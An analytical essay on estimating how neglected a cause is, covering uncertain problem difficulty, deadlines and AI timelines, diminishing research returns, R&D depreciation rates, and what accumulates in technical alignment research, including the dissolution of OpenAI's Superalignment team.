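People who do have a best guess about a problem's difficulty can make a different mistake. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* (finm, 2024) describes an argument sometimes made for joining a cause. The argument is that the world is not quite on track to solve some enormous problem and a final push would be enough, so nearly all the value of a solution depends on that push.

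Suppose the rest of the world will put 100 units of effort into a problem and a group of newcomers can add 10. If the problem's difficulty could be anything from 10 to 1,000 units, with equal weight on every doubling, the extra 10 units raise the chance of success by ln(110/100)/ln(1,000/10), or about 2 percentage points. If the range runs from 1 to 10,000, they raise it by about 1 percentage point. A group that considered only its best guess of, say, 105 units would think its contribution decided the outcome. finm recommends "moderate fatalism" about such problems, meaning that you probably won't make the difference, but the small chance that you will can still justify the work.

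In a reply, Cotton-Barratt agreed that people should beware of single guesses but pointed out that such guesses can also make work look less valuable than it is. A group whose best guess was 500 units would think its 10 units worthless, though they are also worth 2%. He added that extra work on an all-or-nothing problem usually brings the solution earlier and seldom determines whether the problem is ever solved, except where the world needs the solution by a particular time. finm answered that "solving" in his model meant solving by some date.

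Averaging causes more trouble when scale and tractability depend on each other. In an example from finm, a coin flip decides which of two puzzles is in a box. One pays $1,000 but has a less than 0.1% chance of being solved within an hour, and the other pays $1 and is trivially easy. The average reward is about $500 and the average chance of success is about a half, so multiplying the averages values an hour's work at about $250, when it is really worth less than $1. Similarly, an estimator who suspects that the most valuable version of a problem is also the hardest has to calculate kB for each version and then average the results.

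### Partial success and separate lines of attack

Neither formula counts the value of a partial solution. Where half an answer has half the value, an extra dollar does some good even if the problem is never fully solved. Cotton-Barratt conceded in the Global Priorities Project discussion that treating progress as pure success or failure is "not always a good model". Breaking a problem into smaller questions doesn't necessarily fix this, because one of them may contain nearly all the difficulty.

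They also treat all past effort as a single sum. Wu (2026), in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, models someone who thinks up possible approaches, each of which may be sound or hopeless, and divides effort among them. Only effort on a sound approach can succeed, and it succeeds faster if the problem is easy. After a run of failures, what the solver should believe depends on how much effort went into each approach, not only on the total.

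For example, suppose each approach has a 50% chance of being sound, and a sound one succeeds at a rate of 1 per unit of effort. If a stock of 10 units of fruitless work all went into one approach, that approach is almost certainly hopeless, and more work on it succeeds at a rate below 0.0001. If the same stock was spread evenly over ten approaches, each still has a 27% chance of being sound, and more work on any of them succeeds at a rate of 0.27.

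Wu's results also help explain the 1/z rule. If the solver knows how difficult the problem is, the best plan is to work on each approach for a fixed amount of effort, drop it for good and think of another. Each new approach is as promising as the first, so the chance of success per unit of effort doesn't fall as failures accumulate, and dividing by the stock would be wrong. If the solver doesn't know whether the problem is easy or hard, each failure is some evidence that it is hard. Wu finds that the solver should then put more effort into each approach before trying a new one, and should return to approaches that had seemed exhausted.

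This pessimism has a limit in Wu's model, which has only two levels of difficulty. Once the solver is nearly sure that the problem is hard, further failures barely change the estimate, and the chance of success per unit of effort levels off at the rate for a hard problem. The chance keeps falling in proportion to 1/z only if the solver's uncertainty about the difficulty spans many powers of ten.

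### When other funders react

The external-funder formula also requires that nobody else changes their plans because of the donor's gift. Cotton-Barratt thought this was approximately true but expected exceptions in both directions. A gift might attract other money by showing that the problem is worth working on, or it might take the best remaining opportunity and lead other funders to give less. He guessed that other funders would react little in the very short term, that the effect could go either way in the medium term, and that the gift might displace other funding in the long run.

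The size of the effect depends on when others react. Suppose that a donor gives an extra dollar to fusion, spending grows by 3% a year, and another funder withdraws a dollar next year in response. The gift has only brought a dollar of spending forward by a year, and its value to fusion drops from $22 to $0.63, not counting whatever the other funder does with the withdrawn dollar. The donor is effectively in the single-funder case, where the stock is the right divisor. If the other funder takes ten years to withdraw, the gift is worth about $5.60. If the gift instead attracts another dollar next year, the two dollars together are worth about $43.

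## Counting future effort when there is a deadline

Some problems have a deadline. If a company will deploy a dangerous AI system in five years, methods for making it safe are useful only if researchers find them before then. The relevant total (Z) is therefore all the work the field will have done by the deadline, which is the stock plus everything people will spend before then. Future spending is a projection, so an estimate of Z should state the date and growth rate it assumes.

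Neither of the usual counts gives this total. Suppose the two fields in the opening example keep spending $100 million a year each, and both problems have a deadline in five years. By then the older field will have spent $3.5 billion and the newer one $600 million, which makes the newer field about six times as neglected. Measured by stock, it is thirty times as neglected, and measured by annual spending, the two are equally neglected. If the deadline is thirty years away, the totals are $6 billion and $3.1 billion, and the newer field is about twice as neglected.

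### Work that other people will do later

People who estimate neglectedness often add up a long-term problem's importance over a century or more but count only this year's work on it. Ord, for example, gives the risk of extinction from natural causes per century, while most of his spending comparisons are annual. This mismatch makes long-term problems look more neglected than they are.

Suppose two parents care as much about their distant descendants as about their own daughter, and can pay for either her university education or a descendant's. Their daughter already has plenty of support and nobody is doing anything for the descendant, so the descendant looks far more neglected. But the descendant will have parents of her own, who will probably try to pay for her education. The right count includes everything people will do for her before she starts university. But if she needs help that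 has to come before her parents are born, they can't provide it.

Leaving out future work always understates the total, which matters even if, as some would say, the point is obvious and writers cite present spending only to give a rough idea of how little is happening. Future work counts because later generations can still act on later risks, whereas nobody can later save a person who dies of malaria this year. Some readers might hear this as the old excuse for leaving future problems to future people. A common answer, that future lives matter as much as present ones, is a good reason to give long-term problems a high score for scale, but it doesn't reduce the amount of work that other people will do on them. Comparing broad groups of causes, such as global health and the long-term future, doesn't avoid the mismatch, because the groups have different time horizons.

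The effect of today's gifts on later ones is harder to account for. If a gift starts a lasting rise in spending, the donor has changed the future effort as well as added to it.

Converting everything to a yearly rate works if risk and funding are both constant. It works badly for AI, where the risk may be tiny this year and much larger over the century. 80,000 Hours has no general solution for differences in future effort, but it offers two partial remedies. The first is to avoid extremely low neglectedness scores, which on its scale mean a very crowded field. The second is to consider expected future resources as well as current ones. Z quantifies the second remedy for a problem with a deadline.

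### The chance of success by the deadline

Under the log-uniform model, with the difficulty somewhere between z and an upper limit y, a field succeeds in time if the difficulty is less than Z. The probability of this is

ln(Z/z) / ln(y/z)

An extra dollar today raises Z by one dollar. The slope of this expression with respect to Z is therefore what the dollar adds to the chance of success by the deadline:

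1 / (Z ln(y/z))

The dollar's value is this multiplied by the benefit of having a solution in time. The yearly benefit in the earlier formulas drops out, assuming that a solution found years before the deadline is worth no more than one found just in time.

Under steady growth the total also grows at the rate f, so for a deadline T years away

Z = z(1+f)ᵀ

The table applies this to a field that has spent $600 million and grows by 20% a year, with y set at $60 billion, a hundred times the stock.

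| Deadline | Total to the deadline | Share already spent | Chance of success in time | Added by a $6 million gift today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | $600 million | 100% | 0% | 0.22 percentage points |
| In 5 years | $1,490 million | 40% | 20% | 0.087 percentage points |
| In 10 years | $3,720 million | 16% | 40% | 0.035 percentage points |

A later deadline makes the field more likely to succeed but the gift less important. If the deadline is imminent, Z is almost the same as z, so the stock is the right divisor and the growth forecast hardly matters. With one year left, Z is $660 million at 10% growth and $780 million at 30%. With ten years left, the same growth rates give $1.6 billion and $8.3 billion, so most of the uncertainty about the gift's value comes from the forecast.

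Differences in growth between fields also matter more when the deadline is further away. The slow and fast fields from the earlier comparison, which grow by 10% and 100% a year, will have almost equal totals next year. With a deadline in five years, the fast field's total is $19.2 billion and the slow field's is $1.8 billion, so the slow field is eleven times as neglected. Measured by annual spending, it would be three times as neglected.

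### Short and long AI timelines

People in AI safety often take the deadline to be the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human ability across most intellectual work. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, Google DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis now expects AGI in 2028 or 2029. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports a much later median forecast of 2050 from LEAP, a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The panel uses a demanding definition, which requires AI to outperform the top tenth of professionals on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost.

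For the $600 million field, a deadline in two years gives a total of $864 million, and one in 24 years gives $47.7 billion. The gift therefore adds 55 times as much to the chance of success under the short forecast. Changing the growth rate to 10% or 30% moves the short-forecast total only to $726 million or $1,014 million, but it moves the long-forecast total to $5.9 billion or $326 billion. The last figure is well above y, where success is certain in the model and the gift adds nothing.

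Both forecasts should be treated with caution. In December 2025, Hassabis still thought AGI could be five to ten years away, and he has acknowledged that some of his urgent language is meant to make governments and the public take the technology seriously. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most, experts had underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies had been only slightly too optimistic. This is evidence against relying heavily on the 2050 date, though 18 months of results can't show whether a forecast about the next 24 years is right.

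A donor who considers both dates plausible should average the gift's effect in each case rather than the dates. The short case accounts for 98% of the gift's expected effect if the two are equally likely, and 86% if the short case has a 10% chance. Using the average date of 13 years would give a divisor of $6.4 billion, but the correct divisor for even odds is $1.7 billion.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, made this argument for giving early deadlines more attention than their probability alone would justify. He compared AI arriving within 20 years ("soon") with AI arriving 20 to 70 years away ("later"). In his model, the value of an extra unit of work on the soon problem, relative to the later one, is the product of three ratios:

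- the probability that AI comes soon, divided by the probability that it comes later
- the relevance of today's work if AI comes soon, divided by its relevance if AI comes later
- the total work done by the deadline if AI comes later, divided by the total if AI comes soon

Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute gave median estimates of 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Their product implies that work on the soon problem is about 3.3 times as valuable, even though the researchers thought AI was much more likely to come later. There were only eight estimates for the first ratio and five for each of the others, and they varied so much that the product is 0.12 with the lowest estimate of every ratio and 153 with the highest. The probabilities are also more than a decade old, and Hassabis's date now falls well inside the "soon" period.

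### Early and late dollars

The formula for Z treats a dollar spent today and a dollar spent just before the deadline as equally useful. Taken literally, it implies that funders should wait, because a dollar invested at 3% interest for ten years becomes $1.34, which would add more to Z than a dollar spent now.

Waiting to spend is risky when nobody knows the date of the deadline, because money unspent by then funds no research. Fields also can't make good use of a sudden large increase in funding. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a funder who accumulates research and influence over AI development before AGI arrives. In its main estimate, doubling a year's research spending produces only 23% more progress that year. By the same formula, ten times the spending produces about twice the progress, so a funder who saved ten annual budgets and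 spent them all in the last year would get about two years' worth of progress instead of ten.

Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders should spend 5% to 35% of their capital each year, when the actual rate was at most 3%. The highest recommended rate assumes a median AGI date of 2030 and a hard safety problem. These results depend on around forty inputs, and Cook says he sometimes spent no more than five minutes on an estimate. The model also allows for a warning shortly before AGI. If funders could spend 10% of their money in the six months after the warning, their expected success rose by 36%, so keeping some money for late spending can be useful even if saving everything is a mistake.

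Early work may also be less relevant, because the people doing it know less about the systems they will have to make safe. Cotton-Barratt therefore weights all work by its relevance. Suppose that the $600 million field has ten years left and that work done more than five years before the deadline counts for half. The weighted total is then $2.97 billion instead of $3.72 billion, and a dollar spent today adds 50 cents to it. If we ignore a small change in the logarithm, the dollar is 37% less effective. The loss is less than half because the discount also applies to other people's early work.

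Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note from a research nonprofit, compares scenarios in which AI takes over all AI research and development by 2027, 2035 or 2045. It estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be 30–50% more valuable in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one. Someone trying to prevent a takeover should therefore focus on the 2027 scenario only if they could reduce the risk by at least that much more in it. With 20% annual growth, the formula for Z easily meets this condition, because eight more years make the total 4.3 times as large.

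But the formula assumes that the field can use the money in time. Forethought doubts that new projects could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars before 2027, since they would have to find and train people first. It therefore advises funders to focus on scenarios closer to 2035, and advises experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately to focus on shorter timelines.

### When a gift changes later spending

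The formula also assumes that other people's spending before the deadline stays the same. Cotton-Barratt called this assumption "particularly questionable" and built a second model at the opposite extreme, where existing work drives all growth. If a donor raises the total by 1% today, it stays 1% higher until the deadline. An extra dollar then becomes (1+f)ᵀ dollars by that date, and its effect on the chance of success is

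(1+f)ᵀ / (Z ln(y/z)) = 1 / (z ln(y/z))

The growth terms cancel, so the stock is the right divisor no matter how far away the deadline is. For the $600 million field with ten years left, the gift is therefore about six times as valuable as it would be if nobody reacted.

In the comparison of soon and later AI, the second model omits the relevance term and uses the ratio of past work (median estimate 3) instead of the ratio of total work by the deadline. This makes work on the soon problem 0.66 times as valuable as work on the later one. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models. He inferred that neither problem is orders of magnitude more valuable to work on than the other, and that work aimed at later AI is useful mainly for attracting more people and money.

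Much of the growth may have little to do with any one donor. Forethought expects governments and other institutions to become aware of takeover risk and spend more on reducing it if AI takes longer to arrive. That spending increases Z without multiplying the gift. Cook and Corlouer think the biggest weakness of their model, especially for long timelines, is probably its poor treatment of research by outsiders.

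Other funders might also give less. In the fusion example, a gift still had some value if another funder withdrew a dollar a year later, because the gift made the solution arrive sooner. With a fixed deadline, a gift achieves nothing if another funder withdraws the same amount before the deadline, unless early work is more useful than late work. A withdrawal after the deadline does not affect the gift's value.

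### Deadlines that people can move

People can sometimes change the deadline. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, points out that AI companies or governments could lengthen timelines by slowing or pausing development of the most advanced systems. Bostrom (2026) argues that the best course is often to reach AGI capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. On that plan, the deadline for safety methods comes after the first AGI.

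In the model, an extra year multiplies Z by 1+f. For the $600 million field, this raises the chance of success in time by ln(1.2)/ln(100), or about 4 percentage points, whether the original deadline was five years away or ten. To get the same improvement without a delay, funders would have to add about $300 million to the total for a five-year deadline, or $740 million for a ten-year one. The extra year helps only if safety spending continues through it. Bostrom also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

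## How past work changes the value of new work

The formulas so far include only one effect of past work, which is that the next dollar achieves less the more a field has already spent. But past work can also make new work more productive, as the microscope did for later biologists. Some past work stops mattering because people forget it or because it concerned something that no longer exists. People working at the same time can also hinder each other, even in a field with little past work. A single count of resources combines all these effects.

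### Crowding by flow and crowding by stock

Economists who study growth separate them with an ideas production function:

N = θ × L^λ × A^φ

N is the number of new ideas a field finds in a year, L is the number of researchers it has now, and A is the number of ideas it has accumulated. The constant θ reflects how productive the field is in general. Differentiating with respect to L gives the number of ideas that one more researcher adds this year:

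∂N/∂L = λθ × L^(λ−1) × A^φ

The term L^(λ−1) represents crowding by flow, which depends only on how many people are working now. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers find twice as many ideas. If λ is below 1, some researchers duplicate each other's work, and each extra researcher adds less than the last.

The term A^φ represents the effect of the stock on the value of new work. A larger stock can lower that value because researchers have already made the easy discoveries, or raise it because they can build on earlier results. Most fields have some of both effects, and φ is the balance between them. It is below 0 if the first effect is stronger and above 0 if the second is.

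The table shows what happens to the next researcher's contribution when one quantity doubles and the other stays the same.

| λ | φ | Current researchers double | Accumulated ideas double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0 | × 0.84 | no change |
| 1 | −1 | no change | × 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.5 | no change | × 1.41 |
| 0.75 | −1.4 | × 0.84 | × 0.38 |

A neglectedness estimate that divides by annual resources fits the first row best, and one that divides by past resources fits the second. In the third row, the usual argument for neglected fields is reversed, because the next researcher does more good where others have already done a lot. The last row gives the values that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses for technology in the economy as a whole, where both kinds of crowding matter. The paper assumes its value of λ based on earlier work.

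A measures ideas, while the stock z measures money. If nobody duplicates work (λ = 1) and φ = −1, each dollar raises A by an amount proportional to 1/A. A² then rises by the same amount with every dollar, so A grows with the square root of z. The value of the next dollar falls as 1/√z, which is slower than the 1/z of logarithmic returns. More negative values of φ bring the curve closer to a logarithmic one.

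### Are ideas getting harder to find?

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared research effort with the growth it produced in various industries, products and firms. Effort had risen substantially, and growth per researcher had fallen sharply. The paper's best-known case is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip. Sustaining that doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

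Only part of the 18-fold increase comes from using up easy ideas. If λ is 0.75, 18 times as many researchers do only 8.7 times as much useful research, because some of their work is duplicated.

The sign of φ also depends on what we count as an idea. If the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, it grows about a million-fold in forty years. Each researcher today is far less productive than their predecessors if we count doublings, but about 58,000 times more productive if we count transistors added. A neglectedness estimate depends on the share of a problem that research solves, and neither unit obviously measures that.

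Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) challenge the pessimistic reading in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. They tracked the patents of all US firms over 45 years and found that the average number of patents per unit of research input had increased. Firms whose patenting grew faster also had faster productivity growth, and this relationship was fairly steady over the period. The part of firms' growth that patents don't explain declined. This is good evidence that research still produces at least as many patents per unit of input as it used to, but the amount of knowledge in a patent can vary. If firms now patent smaller advances, patents per dollar could rise even as important discoveries became more expensive.

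Estimates for AI software put φ above zero when the unit is efficiency. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a figure from earlier studies of fields such as computer vision and computer chess, where 1% growth in research input went with about 1.25% growth in software efficiency. Its default corresponds to a φ of about 0.68 in the equation above, though the underlying parameter is uncertain across a roughly tenfold range. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that such estimates are probably too high. They come from years when computing power was growing rapidly, so they may credit researchers with gains that depended on that growth. They also cover only the efficiency of training AI systems, not running them.

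### Logarithmic returns across a field

The earlier argument for logarithmic returns concerned one problem of unknown difficulty. Cotton-Barratt proposed a "law of logarithmic returns" for whole fields, which contain many different problems. He uses "law" only as in "Moore's law", to mean a good first approximation.

Suppose a field has thirty problems that are equally valuable to solve. Ten cost about $1 million each, ten cost $10 million each and ten cost $100 million each. If researchers start with the easiest, the first $10 million solves ten problems, the next $100 million solves ten more, and the next $1 billion solves the last ten. Each roughly tenfold increase in total spending therefore yields the same progress. This argument works only if the problems' difficulties are spread fairly evenly over several powers of ten and the benefits of solving them don't depend much on difficulty.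 It also fails if one discovery matters far more than all the others, in which case Cotton-Barratt recommends returning to the model for a single problem.

Returns can be close to logarithmic even if researchers don't choose their problems well. In one of his simulations, they knew nothing about the problems and worked on all of them at once. With 100 problems, each 5% harder than the one before, raising the total from 1,000 to 2,000 units of work divided the value of further work by 1.4, whereas logarithmic returns would have divided it by 2. With 200 such problems, the value was divided by 1.9. He suspects this small discrepancy is an artefact, because it arises when the field runs out of problems, and real fields tend to open new questions as they grow.

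The philosopher Nicholas Rescher had inferred the same law in his 1978 book *Scientific Progress* from the observation that first-rate discoveries arrive at a steady pace while the resources of science grow exponentially, which is what logarithmic returns would produce. Cotton-Barratt adds that the number of newly approved drugs in the United States has grown roughly linearly with time despite exponentially growing spending, though he is unsure how much of this comes from using up the easy drugs. Regulation is another possible cause. Approvals fell from an average of 31 a year in the 1990s to 24 a year in the 2000s, which the industry partly blames on stricter approval guidelines.

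If the law holds, researchers can estimate the returns from a field's history. In Cotton-Barratt's example, medical research spending grows by 3% a year and adds six months of healthy life expectancy every decade. Each 3% increase in the total then adds 0.6 months, so a doubling adds about 14 months.

But observations like Rescher's can't show whether the crowding comes from the stock or the flow. A steady number of discoveries from an exponentially growing workforce could mean that the easy discoveries are gone, or that the extra researchers mostly duplicate each other's work, with λ near zero. Under steady growth the stock and the flow rise at the same rate, so both explanations fit the data equally well. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* includes a variant of its model in which the growth of technology depends on the logarithm of the number of current researchers and nothing is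 used up. In that variant, the next researcher's contribution is inversely proportional to the size of the current workforce, whatever the field's history.

A sudden change in funding would more clearly separate the effects of duplicated work from those of running out of easy discoveries. If a field's budget suddenly doubled, duplication would lower the output per researcher immediately, while the loss of easy discoveries would lower it gradually.

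### Returns in young fields

Cotton-Barratt expects the logarithmic law to break down at the beginning and end of a field. Early returns may be higher than it predicts and late returns lower. In *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, Wagner-Döbler (2001) tested the principle on publication data from nineteenth-century mathematics and physics, measuring progress by first-rate contributors and investment by manpower. The principle held in both disciplines except in their early phases, where a square-root law seemed to fit better.

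As a field's total rises from $100 million to $1 billion, the value of the next dollar falls to a tenth under logarithmic returns but only to about a third under square-root returns. If both fields in the opening example were still in their early phase, the newer field's thirtyfold advantage on a cumulative count would shrink to about 5.5-fold.

AI safety is probably young enough for this to matter, but the evidence is limited to two disciplines in one century. Cotton-Barratt doubts that the number of first-rate contributors is a good measure of progress, and Wagner-Döbler found that its relationship with manpower fluctuated strongly over time. Returns seem to diminish most for the best work. When Wagner-Döbler counted new formulas, theorems and axioms instead of first-rate contributors, returns in mathematics were constant or increasing, and Fort and colleagues later found much the same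 for patents.

Still, most of the known departures from the logarithmic law in young fields are in the same direction. Early researchers define the questions and build the tools that later ones use, which raises φ, and 80,000 Hours makes an exception for fields of fewer than a hundred people. Dividing by past spending therefore probably exaggerates how much more the next dollar achieves in AI safety than in a similar but somewhat older field.

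Even a young field can be crowded by its current flow of work. If the number of people working on catastrophic AI risks has grown tenfold since 2022, as 80,000 Hours' figures roughly suggest, and λ is 0.75, duplication alone has cut the next researcher's contribution by 44%. That value of λ comes from the economy as a whole. Duplication could be lower in a field with many unexplored questions and good communication, or higher if everybody follows the same few research programmes.

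### Writing off old work

The stock z counts a dollar spent thirty years ago in full. Statistical agencies face the same difficulty when they add up a country's machines or research, and they solve it with the perpetual inventory method. Each year they write off a fixed share of the old stock and add the new spending:

this year's effective stock = this year's spending + (1 − δ) × last year's effective stock

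Here δ is the depreciation rate. If spending has always grown at the rate f, the effective stock (K) is the earlier series for the stock, with an extra factor of 1−δ for each year that has passed since the spending:

K = R × [1 + (1−δ)/(1+f) + ((1−δ)/(1+f))² + …] = R(1+f)/(f+δ)

When the depreciation rate δ is 0, this formula gives the stock, and when δ is 100%, it gives the flow, R. An estimator who uses either measure therefore implicitly assumes a depreciation rate.

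The table shows the effective stock of two fields. One spends $100 million this year after growing by 20% annually. The other is the older field in the opening example, which has spent $100 million in each of the past thirty years.

| Depreciation rate | Field growing by 20% a year | Older field |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $600 million | $3,000 million |
| 15% | $343 million | $662 million |
| 40% | $200 million | $250 million |
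| 100% | $100 million | $100 million |

The newer field in that example has spent $100 million, all of it this year, so its effective stock is $100 million at any depreciation rate. Without depreciation, it is 30 times as neglected as the older field. The ratio falls to 6.6 at 15% depreciation and 2.5 at 40%.

Even slow decay can change which of two fields is more neglected. In the earlier comparison, the field growing 100% a year has a smaller stock but a larger annual budget than the field growing 10% a year. Their effective stocks are equal when the decay rate δ is about 10%, and at higher rates the slower-growing field is more neglected.

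### When the depreciation rate matters

A funder who gives to a field with steady growth and no deadline may not need to know δ. Suppose that the good a field does each year is proportional to the logarithm of its effective stock and, as before, that a year's benefit has the same present value whenever it comes. An extra dollar is then worth 1/K this year, times a constant. Next year only 1−δ of the dollar survives, in a stock that has grown to (1+f)K. Adding up all the years gives

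1/K × [1 + (1−δ)/(1+f) + ((1−δ)/(1+f))² + …] = 1/K × (1+f)/(f+δ) = 1/R

The depreciation rate cancels out because faster decay makes a dollar count for more this year, when there is less old work beside it, but also makes its effect fade sooner. Annual spending is still the right divisor for a donor whose dollar would otherwise never reach the field. A funder choosing between this year and next gains 1/R minus 1/((1+f)R) by spending now, which equals 1/z at any depreciation rate.

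The cancellation is exact only when growth is steady. The two fields in the opening example have the same budget but different histories. If both keep spending $100 million a year and δ is 15%, an extra dollar does about 2.6 times as much good in the newer field over all future years. That is less than the ratio of 6.6 implied by their effective stocks, but more than the ratio of 1 implied by their budgets.

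The depreciation rate can matter a great deal when there is a deadline. The next table shows a case where the field grows by 20% a year and only its effective stock in five years matters.

| Depreciation rate | Effective stock at the deadline | What remains of a dollar spent today | Divisor for a dollar spent today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1,493 million | 100 cents | $1.5 billion |
| 15% | $853 million | 44 cents | $1.9 billion |
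| 40% | $498 million | 8 cents | $6.4 billion |

The divisor in the last column is the stock at the deadline divided by the share of the dollar that survives until then. For a dollar spent just before the deadline, the divisor is the stock in the second column. Fast decay therefore makes a field look more neglected to a late donor and much less neglected to an early one. This ignores the difficulty of using a lot of money at the last moment.

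### Measured rates for research and advertising

National accountants traditionally assumed that business research loses 15% of its value a year. Li and Hall (2016), in *Depreciation of Business R&D Capital*, estimated the rate for ten research-intensive US industries. Nobody can observe it directly, because companies rarely sell their research and so it has no market price. Li and Hall assumed instead that a company keeps adding to its research budget until the last dollar only just pays for itself in later profits. They supposed that research starts to raise profits after two years, that this contribution then shrinks by δ annually, and that companies expect a return of 8.9%. The value of δ that best explains the companies' actual research budgets and sales is the estimate. These are six of the ten:

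| Industry | Public companies, 1989–2008 | Whole industry, 1987–2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmaceuticals | 15.1% | 11.2% |
| Semiconductors | 29.3% | 22.6% |
| Software | 35.0% | 30.8% |
| Computers and peripherals | 53.5% | 36.3% |
| Aerospace | 88.0% | 33.9% |
| Motor vehicles | 56.0% | 73.3% |

A field that spends $100 million a year and grows by 20% has an effective stock of $385 million at the lowest rate in the right-hand column and $129 million at the highest.

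The estimates depend heavily on the assumed return. US carmakers earned little in this period, which in the model can result from either low returns or research that quickly lost its value. When Li and Hall lowered the assumed return from 8.9% to 1%, the estimated industry-wide depreciation rate for motor vehicles dropped from 73.3% to 11.9%.

Other methods have problems too. Some researchers infer depreciation from the age at which companies stop paying to renew their patents. This misses unpatented research and gives little information about the most valuable patents, because the fees are too low for anyone to let those lapse. Others relate past research to a company's output, profits or stock-market value. For drugs and medical instruments, one study of US firms estimated a depreciation rate of 15% from market values and −11% from output, where a negative rate means that old research gained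 value. Asking companies hasn't worked well either. Britain's statistics office surveyed 1,701 firms and found a median useful life of six years, but when the same person answered twice for the same company, the answers differed by 3.9 years on average.

All of these rates concern private profit. Li and Hall point out that research depreciates for its owner because something better replaces it or competitors catch up, not because it wears out like a machine. When a drug's patent expires and other firms start to make it, the inventor's profit collapses, but the knowledge remains intact and more patients may benefit from it. Li and Hall attribute the low rate in pharmaceuticals partly to strong patent protection, so the figure reflects how long companies can keep rivals out as well as how long their discoveries stay useful. Their comparison with Japan suggests the same, with a rate of 20.2%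 for Japanese transport equipment against 73.3% for US motor vehicles. Li and Hall attribute this gap to Japanese firms having a technological edge and being able to keep more of the returns. The periods and assumed returns differ between the countries, but engineering knowledge itself is unlikely to decay more than three times as fast in the US as in Japan.

Advertising has a similar model. In 1962 the economists Marc Nerlove and Kenneth Arrow treated a company's goodwill among customers as a stock (G) that advertising (w) builds up and that otherwise decays:

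dG/dt = w − δG

This is the perpetual inventory method in continuous time. Researchers estimate δ from how quickly the effect of past advertising on sales fades. They can check the estimate by using it to calculate how much companies should advertise and comparing that with actual spending. Goodwill usually decays faster than research. In their accounts of US companies' intangible investment, Corrado, Hulten and Sichel assumed that brands lose 60% of their value a year. At that rate, the example field would have an effective stock of $150 million. Some of this loss happens because customers forget products they no longer see. But because researchers infer goodwill from sales, the loss also includes customers who remember the brand but prefer a rival's.

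### Whether decay makes room for new work

Old work can lose value without easy opportunities becoming available again, so anyone estimating neglectedness has to know whether both have happened.

Suppose a security team has found all the obvious flaws in a program, and the developer then replaces it with a new program that has obvious flaws of its own. The team's past work no longer helps anyone or reduces the value of new work, so it makes sense to exclude it and divide by the effective stock. An alignment method that works only on AI models nobody uses any more may be similar, and so may a relationship with an official who has left office.

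When a drug company loses its profits to competitors, its research has depreciated, but nobody can discover the same drug again. Later researchers can build on the discovery and have one fewer easy discovery to make, so the old spending should still be counted in full. An estimator who applied Li and Hall's depreciation rates to openly published research would undercount work that is still in use and make an old field look more neglected than it is.

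## What accumulates in technical alignment research

Technical alignment research produces papers, software, trained people and knowledge that stays inside the company that discovered it. All of these belong to the cumulative stock, but they benefit different people and lose value in different ways.

| What accumulates | Who can use it | How it loses value |
|---|---|---|
| Published results | Anyone who can read the papers | Later findings correct them, or developers build systems to which they don't apply |
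| Software and benchmarks (standard tests) | Anyone, if the developers release them | Models outgrow the tests, or nobody maintains the code |
| Trained researchers | Their employers and the people they teach | They leave the field, or their skills go out of date |
| Unpublished knowledge inside companies | Staff with access to it | Staff leave, or the company replaces the systems concerned |

One salary often pays for several things that accumulate. A researcher who spends a year on a paper also gains skill, and may leave code and unwritten advice for colleagues. Measuring money or researcher-years counts that year once, while adding the number of papers to the number of people would count it twice.

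Unpublished knowledge is the hardest to count. Suppose two companies each spend $10 million discovering the same flaw in a training method, and neither publishes. The field's stock rises by $20 million, but a third company would have to spend another $10 million to find the flaw. But if one of the first two companies builds the dangerous system, its private knowledge is as useful as a published paper would have been.

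Outsiders can't tell how much research companies leave unpublished. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports that one former employee, the governance researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI.

### What remained when OpenAI closed a safety team

OpenAI's Superalignment team worked on controlling AI systems far more capable than people. According to The Next Web, OpenAI announced the team in 2023, promised it 20% of the company's computing power, and dissolved it in May 2024 after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reports that the company said it would integrate the team's work more deeply with its other research teams. Kokotajlo estimated that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety across OpenAI were left by August 2024.

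That nearly halved the number of people doing this work at OpenAI, but the field as a whole lost much less. Some of those who stayed moved to teams where they could work on similar projects, and others took their skills elsewhere. Jan Hendrik Kirchner, whom Goldman lists as leaving OpenAI, co-wrote *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), which describes a study from Anthropic, a rival developer. The study also cites a 2023 publication by Leike and Sutskever for the idea that AI developers may eventually let AI systems do alignment research, so part of the team's thinking survived in print. In such cases, a field can lose knowledge that nobody wrote down, such as which experiments failed, and staff numbers don't measure how much of this knowledge OpenAI lost.

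OpenAI's promise of computing power to the team is a good reason to count resources only once people have received them. All the sources who spoke to Fortune (2024) said the team never got anything close to 20%. One said OpenAI never told the team whether it meant 20% each year for four years or 5% a year for four years. The first is an annual rate of 20% and would give the team four times as much as the second, which adds up to a cumulative total of 20%.

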